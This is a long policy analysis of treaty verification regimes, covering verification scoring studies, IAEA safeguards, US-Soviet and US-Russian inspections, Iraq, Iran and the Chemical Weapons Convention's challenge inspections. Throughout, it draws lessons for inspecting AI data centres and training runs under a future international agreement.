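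The score is an imperfect measure of intrusion. The Antarctic Treaty, which scores 17.35, allows its members' observers into every station on the continent at any time, about as much access as a treaty can give. That access is easier to grant because it covers nobody's homeland. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections but does not rank in the top four. The score depends partly on how many separate verification mechanisms a treaty has. A provision for satellites also raises it, even though states use satellites to avoid letting inspectors in.

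The weights can also change the ranking. In an invented example with two variables, Treaty A has many mechanisms but the parties inspect each other, so it scores 0.9 for mechanisms and 0.2 for independence. Treaty B has fewer mechanisms but an international inspectorate, so it scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, B wins by 0.65 to 0.55. If mechanisms count double, A wins by 0.67 to 0.57. Miars and colleagues report that multilateral treaties have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons, but their weights favour features that two-party treaties tend to have. They published a tool that lets users change the weights, and they say the link between risk and verification remains loose whether or not the variables count equally.

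### Whether strict inspection puts states off

The finding most relevant to how much a regime can demand comes from *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues. They examined the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that never ratified it. If intrusive inspection deters governments from ratifying, the gap should be wider for treaties with more of it. They found no statistically significant relationship, only a weak correlation between more demanding verification and slightly smaller gaps.

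This is mildly encouraging, but the test could easily miss a real effect. Sánchez García and colleagues measured intrusiveness by the number of verification mechanisms, so a treaty with one very invasive inspection would look milder than a treaty with three trivial ones. Their measure of reluctance is also flawed. It leaves out states that dislike inspection so much that they never sign, and it shows a gap of 100% for the JCPOA because the JCPOA's negotiators designed it as a political agreement that nobody would ratify.

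The main limitation of this evidence is that signed treaties contain only terms that both sides accepted. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, but a treaty database records only a successful ban that needed no inspectors. If governments usually drop inspections that either side would refuse, signed treaties will show little evidence that intrusive inspection deters states from signing, even if the effect is strong. Vaynman's dataset partly corrects this by including pairs of rivals that signed nothing, but the absence of a treaty does not show which inspections were offered.

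Other teams at the sprint used other measures. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) for its June conference lists a "stringency index", which Branchereau, Boekestein and Kelly compared with the number of states that joined, and a four-level "ladder of verification intrusiveness" by another group. Schwab studied only what triggers an inspection, and included only agreements from 1963 onwards on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons that the United States, Russia or China had signed. Each choice is defensible, but there is no agreed scale of intrusiveness, and every filter shrinks an already small sample.

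All of these measures also describe what treaties allow, so a right that nobody has ever used counts the same as one that inspectors use every month.

### The advice for AI

The teams draw different lessons from the same database. Miars and colleagues expect oversight of frontier AI models to stay selective, with reporting duties and inspections that follow specific triggers. They think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to achieve and justify. They may well be right, but their judgement about AI does not follow from the scores. In the treaties they rate most highly, rivals accepted deep access to some of their most sensitive weapons.

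Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" while preparing for an international inspectorate. The first recommendation goes beyond the evidence, because "bilateral" in the dataset means two states inspecting each other. A government that inspects a laboratory on its own territory is acting as an ordinary regulator and doesn't have to admit foreign inspectors.

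Leklem and Maheshwari go furthest, proposing a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, with inspectors as a backstop. In support, they note that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. The dataset has only 21 institutional mechanisms, so a few cases could shift that ratio substantially. The comparison also understates what states would be giving up, because a camera watching a uranium store reveals much less about the rest of the economy than a feed of cloud-computing records.

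Leklem and Maheshwari would also let unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful friend. The host would lose most of its say over when inspectors come, and a harmless anomaly could prompt a visit. They concede that AI differs from past cases in other ways too. Inspection rules would need constant revision, and staffing would be hard because they put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies.

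Sánchez García and colleagues think the politics inside each country will decide whether an agreement lasts. They suspect that strict rules could do more harm in AI than in arms control, because companies, unlike armies, can move to a laxer country. That risk is a good argument for wide membership. Tefera and colleagues, writing about autonomous weapons, would instead have willing states go ahead without the great powers, as they did with the ban on cluster munitions. 111 states signed that ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A similar AI safety agreement might have strict inspections and many members but still leave out most of the computing that inspectors would need to check.

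## The record of nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspections have gone on for more than half a century, long enough to show which treaty rights states honour when someone tries to use them.

Nuclear inspections rest mostly on a bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The five states that had tested a bomb by then (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate on disarmament. So the heaviest inspection falls on states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to reverse this, because the states with the most advanced systems most need inspecting.

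### Auditing declared material

Under a "comprehensive" safeguards agreement, a state reports all its nuclear material and the IAEA audits the report. For each plant, inspectors work out:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg, which is 3 kg less than it should have. The usual cause is measurement error, since some plutonium sticks in the pipes and nobody can weigh it exactly. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so a discrepancy of that size would be serious.

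Inspectors can't measure everything on every visit, so they seal containers and leave cameras running to detect whether anyone has moved anything while they were away. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

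Almost every state that owes these safeguards has accepted them. Hiroshima Prefecture's annual survey of nuclear policy (2026) lists only three non-nuclear NPT members without an agreement as of June 2025: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force. This record is less impressive because many members have hardly anything to inspect. About a hundred states had a simplified arrangement for countries with very little nuclear material.

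An audit also covers only what a state has declared. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings on the same site.

### Special inspections

If a state's reports leave too much unexplained, the agency can ask for a "special inspection", which may go beyond the places agreed for routine visits. In February 1992 the agency's board confirmed that these inspections could include undeclared sites. The agency has used this power twice.

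Romania asked to be inspected in 1992. Its communist government had fallen, and the new one wanted to clear up an old experiment in which scientists had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. Because Romania invited the inspectors, the case is little evidence of how much intrusion states will accept.

North Korea is the only state on which the agency has tried to impose a special inspection. The country had declared that it separated plutonium once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected of holding waste from the undeclared work. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

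North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993 after talks with the United States. Under a deal signed in 1994, it froze its reactors, and the United States promised fuel oil and two new power reactors. The two sides put off the disputed inspection until the new reactors were well under way, and it never happened. In effect, the United States paid to stop future plutonium production and gave up, for the time being, on finding out about past production. The trade was reasonable, but it made the strongest power of the International Atomic Energy Agency look optional.

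No International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspector has been in North Korea since April 2009, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's survey. The agency monitors the country from outside, and in 2025 it reported that an undeclared enrichment plant at Kangson had gained extra cooling units. The agency can tell from such evidence that a plant is probably running, but it can't measure how much enriched uranium the plant produces. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring data centres in much the same way.

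The agency judged that a building Israel bombed in 2007 at Dair Alzour, Syria, was very likely a secret reactor, but it never demanded a special inspection. Syria ignored the agency's requests for years. Inspectors got access in June 2025, after rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad. As in Romania, a new government was revealing its predecessor's secrets. This fits Vaynman's argument that upheaval creates openings, though openness is easier when the secrets embarrass a previous government.

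### The Additional Protocol

The failures in Iraq and North Korea led the IAEA to redesign its inspections from 1993. According to the agency's *Additional Protocol* page, it could take environmental samples and use satellite images under agreements that states had already signed, but it needed new consent to see the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. It sought that consent through the 1997 protocol. AI negotiators could learn from this, because broad wording in the original agreements let the agency add new techniques without asking every state again.

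*Additional Protocol* (2021, updated October 2024), a guide from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, sets out the protocol's main terms. A state must report on its mines, fuel plants, waste, nuclear research and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report the sensitive nuclear equipment it makes and exports, even where no nuclear material is present. An equivalent rule for AI would require states to report chip factories and chip exports as well as data centres.

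Inspectors can then ask for "complementary access" to check that these reports are complete, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. This power would have helped inspectors at Tuwaitha. The agency can also ask to take samples outside the reported locations, but it needs its board's approval to sample across a wide area. States can use managed access, as they can in chemical inspections.

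Environmental sampling makes short visits worthwhile. Inspectors wipe surfaces and send the dust to laboratories, where a few particles can reveal that someone has processed uranium. In Iran, they found processed uranium at an undeclared warehouse in Turquzabad. At another suspected site, Lavisan-Shian, the ground had been levelled, and the agency decided that a visit would be pointless. Computing leaves no such residue, so a host that wiped its machines before inspectors arrived would achieve roughly what the levelling did at Lavisan-Shian, with much less effort and no change visible to satellites.

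The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025, of which 138 also had comprehensive safeguards. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, which would bring the total to 146. Over nearly thirty years, a large majority of the world's states have thus agreed to let international inspectors visit places at a day's notice to look for things the states didn't report. The agency has concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and is still evaluating another 63.

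### States that accepted less

The five nuclear-weapon states have protocols too, but they wrote their own versions. The NPT doesn't require them to accept safeguards, but each volunteers some civilian facilities. India, which never joined the NPT, has a similar arrangement. The table combines the James Martin Center's account of the protocols with the facilities that Hiroshima Prefecture listed for 2024.

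| State | Extra access under its protocol | Facilities under IAEA safeguards, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Civilian sites only, with a national security exclusion | 1 |
| Britain | Limited to activities linked to non-nuclear states | 3 |
| France | Limited to activities linked to non-nuclear states | 3 |
| China | None | 2 |
| Russia | None | 1 |
| India | None | 16 |

The American version of the protocol comes closest to the standard text, but it excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets Washington decide when and where managed access applies. Congress added further conditions in the law that carries out the protocol. The American version also has a different stated purpose, which is to let inspectors practise techniques they can then use in countries without nuclear weapons, rather than to catch the United States cheating.

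This is discouraging for AI, because the two leading AI powers are on this list. The IAEA has spent decades persuading other countries to open up, but in 2024 it had safeguards at only one American storage site and two Chinese facilities. However, the five nuclear-weapon states had little reason to accept more, because the NPT did not forbid them nuclear weapons and inspectors had no banned weapons program to find. An AI agreement that limited the United States and China equally would give each a reason to want inspectors in the other.

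Many non-nuclear states resent the imbalance. Brazil calls the Additional Protocol voluntary and a sovereign decision, and cites a 2010 understanding that it should become universal once nuclear weapons are gone. Iran rejects any demand beyond comprehensive safeguards. Egypt won't sign while Israel stays outside the NPT. Russia, a nuclear state, also describes the protocol as voluntary. At a treaty meeting in 2024, according to a United Nations summary, a group of states warned that turning voluntary measures into duties would damage the IAEA's credibility. A 2025 resolution by the IAEA's member states treats joining the protocol as a sovereign choice that becomes binding once a state has made it.

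Some states that refuse the Additional Protocol still accept inspectors. Argentina and Brazil, former rivals, have both stayed out of it, but they have inspected each other since the early 1990s through a joint agency, which reports more than 3,600 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. They may object less to inspectors than to letting states with nuclear weapons decide what everyone else has to open.

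Brazil is also negotiating a special procedure for its planned nuclear submarine's reactor. It wants the IAEA to track the uranium without learning sensitive design details. This is probably the closest nuclear equivalent to inspecting a military AI system that a treaty permits. Australia, which is to receive nuclear submarines from the United States and Britain, is in similar talks, and China has tried to turn the matter into a wider political debate.

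A supplier can also lower the inspection standard to win a customer. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reported that a proposed agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. The agreement would therefore give the IAEA little help in finding anything hidden.

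### Rivals inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much more intrusive inspection from each other than from the IAEA. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, each could station up to thirty inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans kept inspectors at Votkinsk, about a thousand kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviets kept theirs at Magna, Utah, for thirteen years.

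The Soviet Union was still allowed to build a long-range missile, the SS-25, at Votkinsk, and its first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors needed only to know which missile was leaving the factory, so they stayed outside. They patrolled the perimeter, checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and had a few missile canisters opened each year. The Soviet Union tolerated this permanent foreign presence because its job was so narrow.

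The Americans and Soviets quarrelled over an X-ray scanner that the Americans had installed at the gate of a Soviet missile plant. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, because they thought the images would show more than the treaty required. The governments later settled the dispute, and the inspectors stayed. A similar dispute over what a monitoring device can record seems almost certain in any AI agreement, and it would probably be harder to settle, because a software update can change what the device collects.

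Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, after the thirteen years the treaty allowed for them. The treaty remained in force, but nobody had extended the inspections while relations were good. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty over this. By then American officials had to rely on intelligence that they were unwilling to show in full, and Russia denied the charge. Inspectors might not have found the missile anyway, since their rights did not extend to every possible test site.

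New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to hide their design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the visits stopped. New START did not continue the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, which had lasted under an earlier treaty until 2009.

Both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, saying it was absurd to admit Americans to bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons, and the United States could still count missile silos by satellite, but it could no longer send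 inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried. The treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

### Iraq

Iraq is the clearest case of inspection imposed by force. After a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere, and sanctions would stay until the inspectors were satisfied. No large state has accepted such terms in peacetime.

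Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991, soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. In September, Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found documents on the weapons programme. Inspectors nevertheless supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and dismantled the nuclear programme. Iraq continued to resist until December 1998, when the inspectors left shortly before American and British bombing. They returned in November 2002 and left again before the invasion of March 2003.

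The forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons in 1991, without inspectors present and without keeping good records, so it spent years unable to prove that they were gone. A state that deleted a forbidden AI model without witnesses would find it even harder to prove, since it could have kept a copy.

Coe and Vaynman use their transparency-security trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had so little left to hide. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have shown the United States, which wanted Saddam Hussein gone, how his guards and security services worked. The evidence for this is good. Former inspectors and American officials later described how US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications, and the 1998 bombing hit the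 same guards and security services.

American investigators who interrogated Saddam after his capture favoured another explanation, that he wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988, to suspect he still had chemical weapons. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi records to argue that much of the trouble lay inside the regime, where officials had lied for years, feared punishment for telling the truth, and didn't always carry out orders to cooperate.

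These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice for AI. If spying was the main obstacle, better rules on what inspectors collect would help. If Saddam was bluffing Iran, no inspection design would have worked, because he wanted to avoid an honest report. Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests giving officials and companies a safe way to correct old false declarations.

Iraq also had little to gain from cooperating. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, then US Secretary of State, said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons. Saddam could reasonably conclude that full cooperation would expose him without ending the sanctions.

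### Iran

In exchange for relief from sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, the JCPOA, Iran limited its uranium enrichment, let the IAEA monitor its centrifuge production, and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. That relief depended on the inspectors. The Security Council resolution on the deal, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), cancelled seven earlier resolutions once the Council received the IAEA's report that Iran had done its part. The Council received it in January 2016.

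The deal also set a deadline for disputes over undeclared sites. If the agency asked to visit one, Iran had 14 days to agree or to satisfy the agency some other way. If it did neither, a commission had seven days to decide and Iran had three more to comply, for a maximum of 24 days. The commission's eight members were Iran, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together.

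The 2015 Iran nuclear deal let a majority of its parties order Iran to open an undeclared site, a power found in hardly any other agreement. The process could take up to 24 days, which critics said gave Iran time to clean up. Defenders replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, and the samples from Turquzabad support them. The parties never brought a disputed case to a vote, so nobody knows whether Iran would have obeyed. For AI, 24 days would be far too long, because a set of servers can be erased in a few hours.

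Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and removed the equipment the agency used to monitor the deal in June 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, "which it will not be possible to restore", so later visits could not establish how many centrifuges Iran had built while the cameras were gone.

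Iran also used smaller rights that most states have. From 2023 it barred several experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allows. In 2025 it objected to two more, who had taken documents from the Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. The agency returned the documents twelve days later. Iran correctly pointed out that 125 inspectors remained approved, but a host that chooses which inspectors to exclude can remove the ones who know its facilities best.

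In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, demanded that Iran end enrichment, admit American inspectors and open all its facilities, including military ones. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

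Iran's parliament suspended cooperation within weeks and demanded guarantees for the country's sovereignty and for the safety of its scientists and facilities. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, and in November the agency told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The board then passed a resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement. Britain, France and Germany had already brought back the UN sanctions, so almost all the available pressure had been used, and access had got worse.

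A new war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear facilities came under attack, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). An interim peace accord followed in June. IAEA head Rafael Grossi believed that the accord required inspections, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to allow them, and Tehran indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal lifted sanctions. By November, Murphy reported, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

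Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. At 60% enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for ten bombs. Inspectors knew where this material was before the strikes but have since lost track of it.

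Iran's government blames the attackers for the interruption of inspections. *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that officials considered it "irrational" to expect normal inspections during a war. The four Western powers answered that no technical obstacle stopped inspectors from returning, and the European Union insists that Iran cannot legally suspend its safeguards agreement. Both the legal argument and Iran's complaint seem partly right, since Iran has a plain duty to admit inspectors and two other states bombed sites that were under inspection.

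Other governments will have noticed that Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites Iran had declared to the IAEA. There is no public evidence that either country chose its targets from IAEA data, and both have excellent intelligence of their own. But a state deciding whether to declare its largest AI data centres would reasonably ask whether it was also giving its rivals a list of targets.

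### What access cost and how long it lasted

States have opened their nuclear sites for quite different prices, and the price seems to have affected how the access ended.

| Host | What it received | How access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia, under the INF Treaty | The same rights in America, and the removal of American missiles from Europe | On schedule, after 13 years |
| Russia, under New START | The same rights in America | Paused in 2020, refused in 2022 |
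| Iraq | A ceasefire, and a disputed promise of sanctions relief | Inspectors left before bombing in 1998 and invasion in 2003 |
| Iran, under the 2015 deal | Relief from sanctions | Cut back in 2021, three years after the United States withdrew |
| North Korea, under the 1994 deal | Fuel oil and a promise of two reactors | Collapsed in 2002 amid accusations of secret enrichment |

Equal access gave the steadiest results, which supports Miars and colleagues' point about political symmetry. Offering benefits in return for compliance worked in Iran for as long as the other side kept providing them. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits until after the United States had left. Inspectors had the widest access in Iraq, following its military defeat, but they also got the least cooperation there. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and symmetry did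 not keep New START working once the two governments were on opposite sides of a war.

Legal exit clauses mattered little because a host can bar inspectors without leaving the treaty. Russia did so while it remained a party to New START. Iran's parliament voted to do so within two weeks of the first strikes, and Iran is still in the NPT. A long notice period in an AI treaty would therefore do more to delay a state's formal withdrawal than to keep inspections going.

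Knowledge gained from inspections outlasts them. American analysts still know a great deal about Russian missiles from the years of visits, and this knowledge loses value slowly because missiles stay in service for decades. Knowledge about AI would become outdated much sooner. At the pace the UN advisory board reported, the compute used for the largest training runs would grow about sevenfold in seventeen months, which is how long the agency had been shut out of Iran's bombed sites by November 2026.

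## The record of chemical weapons inspections, and the national laws that limit them

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a stronger right on paper than the nuclear agency has ever had, because a member may not refuse a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, nearly every country in the world, including the United States, China and Russia. Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites about four times a week, but they have never carried out a challenge inspection.

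### Routine visits to chemical plants

States declare the plants that make or handle chemicals of concern, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their importance to weapons makers and to ordinary industry. Inspectors also visit plants that make none of the listed chemicals but might be able to. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports the visits for 2025.

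| Type of plant | What it handles | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Possible weapons ingredients with some legitimate uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Possible weapons ingredients that industry uses in bulk | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted chemicals, on equipment that might make listed ones | 130 |

These 200 visits took place in 39 countries and required fairly little of the hosts. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant. For Schedule 3 and unlisted plants, they give five days' notice and stay no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees. The convention limits the number of visits to Schedule 3 and unlisted plants that a country must accept each year to three plus 5% of its declared sites of these types, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight visits,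 and one with 1,000 would receive at most 20, although the formula alone would give 53.

In 2014, the American Chemical Society reported more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. If that number is still roughly right, inspectors visit the average site once every 25 years.

The unlisted plants are the convention's closest equivalent to commercial data centres, since inspectors visit them because of what their equipment could do. Governments have accepted such inspections for thousands of ordinary factories, but on terms that make a visit to any one factory rare. A cap of 20 visits might matter less for AI, at least at first, because the largest training runs happen at few sites.

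The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), which urged a return to that number. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 but may not be able to afford them. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The organisation's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, which suggests that a large contributor can weaken an inspectorate by withholding money, even if it admits every inspector.

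### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets the timetable for a challenge inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The hours in the table start when the inspection team arrives at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW's Director-General tells the host and the Executive Council which site the team will inspect |
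| Hour 0 | The team lands and shows the host its mandate |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one that contains it |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
| By hour 108 | Talks over the perimeter end, the host's version prevailing if they fail, and the team goes in |
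| The next 84 hours | The team works inside, for longer only if the host agrees |

The rules allow up to eight and a half days between the first warning and the end of a challenge inspection. At a declared chemical plant, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours. The longer delay therefore applies to undeclared sites, which a challenge would usually target. The drafters meant it to give a host time to cover unrelated secrets, but a cheating host could also use it to hide a violation.

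The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop a challenge inspection only in the first 12 hours, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, which is 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the remaining 39 members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain. Few international bodies make it so hard to block an inspection.

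Managed access protects the host more than the vote does. The host can shroud equipment, limit inspectors to a sample of buildings or rooms that they pick, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. It can also satisfy the team by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

Random selection might suit data centres quite well, because a large training run is hard to fit into a small part of a site. Suppose a site has 100 halls and inspectors may choose ten at random. If a forbidden run occupies 20 halls, they have about a 90% chance of entering at least one of them. If it occupies one hall, the chance is 10%. They would still have to recognise the run once inside.

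These rules are much softer than the first American proposal. In 1984 George Bush, then US Vice President, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would allow short-notice inspections the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union objected, as Washington probably expected. In 1987 Moscow accepted the principle of such inspections, and American officials began to worry about what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. By 1991 Washington was proposing delays and alternatives to full access.

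Britain's trial inspections at its own military sites helped to shape the compromise. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where a Foreign Office official described the lessons. The British concluded that, with careful preparation, they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful. The trials are the best evidence that a state could protect nuclear secrets during a challenge inspection, although they used teams of about ten and a large site might need many more.

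### Why nobody has asked for one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW confirmed this in the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) and again that October in a background paper on the convention (2025) for a UN conference. The Director-General's March 2026 review of open cases did not mention any such request.

The United States has accused Iran of violating the convention since the 1990s. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said challenge inspections might be "the most appropriate mechanism" for some such concerns, but the United States did not request one. In November 2018, at the conference held every five years to review the convention, it formally accused Iran of failing to declare part of its chemical weapons programme, but again did not request an inspection.

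Tucker mentions the risk of a retaliatory challenge as one reason for this restraint. If the United States sent inspectors to an Iranian base, Iran could send them to an American one, and Cuba had already accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay. Retaliation probably worries the great powers, but it explains less well why countries with few military secrets have not requested inspections either.

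Secrecy is another obstacle, because a request for a challenge inspection must include the information behind the suspicion. A government whose evidence comes from a spy or an intercepted call may prefer to keep quiet. But in February 2026, five European governments publicly accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine, on the basis of laboratory analysis. They had little to hide about their evidence and still didn't request an inspection, perhaps because a request must name a site and a poisoned body doesn't reveal where the poison was made.

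An inspection that finds nothing can also hurt the accuser. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled shells, and that a pattern of discrepancies was a more realistic hope. The accused state could then present an inconclusive report as proof of innocence. The United States faced a similar problem in 1993, before the convention took effect, when it insisted that the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was carrying weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China demanded an apology, which Washington refused, and Chinese officials still cite the episode. That history might make an American government more hesitant to accuse China of a hidden training run.

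An accused state's allies can obstruct the process more after an inspection than before it. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Council needs two thirds of all its members for its other decisions on matters of substance. Fourteen of the 41 members can therefore block any response to a damning report. An accuser that expects this outcome gains little from requesting an inspection.

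The fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the Council will do nothing, seems to explain the most cases. States with a lot to protect also fear retaliation. The unused right may also have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that, and a government planning to cheat will have noticed that accusers never use it.

Members have also neglected the preparations. By May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 20 had given no usable information on visas. In a scenario from Tucker's workshop, a team of 30 had to fly to a distant country, but the two airlines that flew there had only 20 seats a day between them. The legal minimum is 12 hours' notice, but teams could take much longer to arrive.

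### Syria and the substitutes

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb. International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that the declared stockpile was gone. But Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its forces went on using chemical weapons.

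One reason no member requested a challenge inspection in Syria is that members already had something close to one. When Syria joined, the Council authorised inspectors to visit any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. From 2014, the OPCW also sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical attacks had happened. A joint team with the UN assigned blame until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017, and the following year OPCW members voted to set up their own investigation team. That team first blamed Syrian forces in 2020, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts.

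President Bashar al-Assad's government never let the investigation team into Syria, so the team built its cases from witnesses, samples, videos and flight records. Chemical attacks produce plenty of such evidence. A forbidden AI training run would leave no victims or craters, so investigators shut out of a data centre would have much less evidence to use.

After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets. Inspectors had visited one of the sites, a research centre at Barzah, twice in 2017 and reported nothing inconsistent with the convention. The allies plainly didn't believe that result, and they may have had good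 intelligence. But a government that is willing to disregard a clean report has little use for an inspection, except to persuade other countries.

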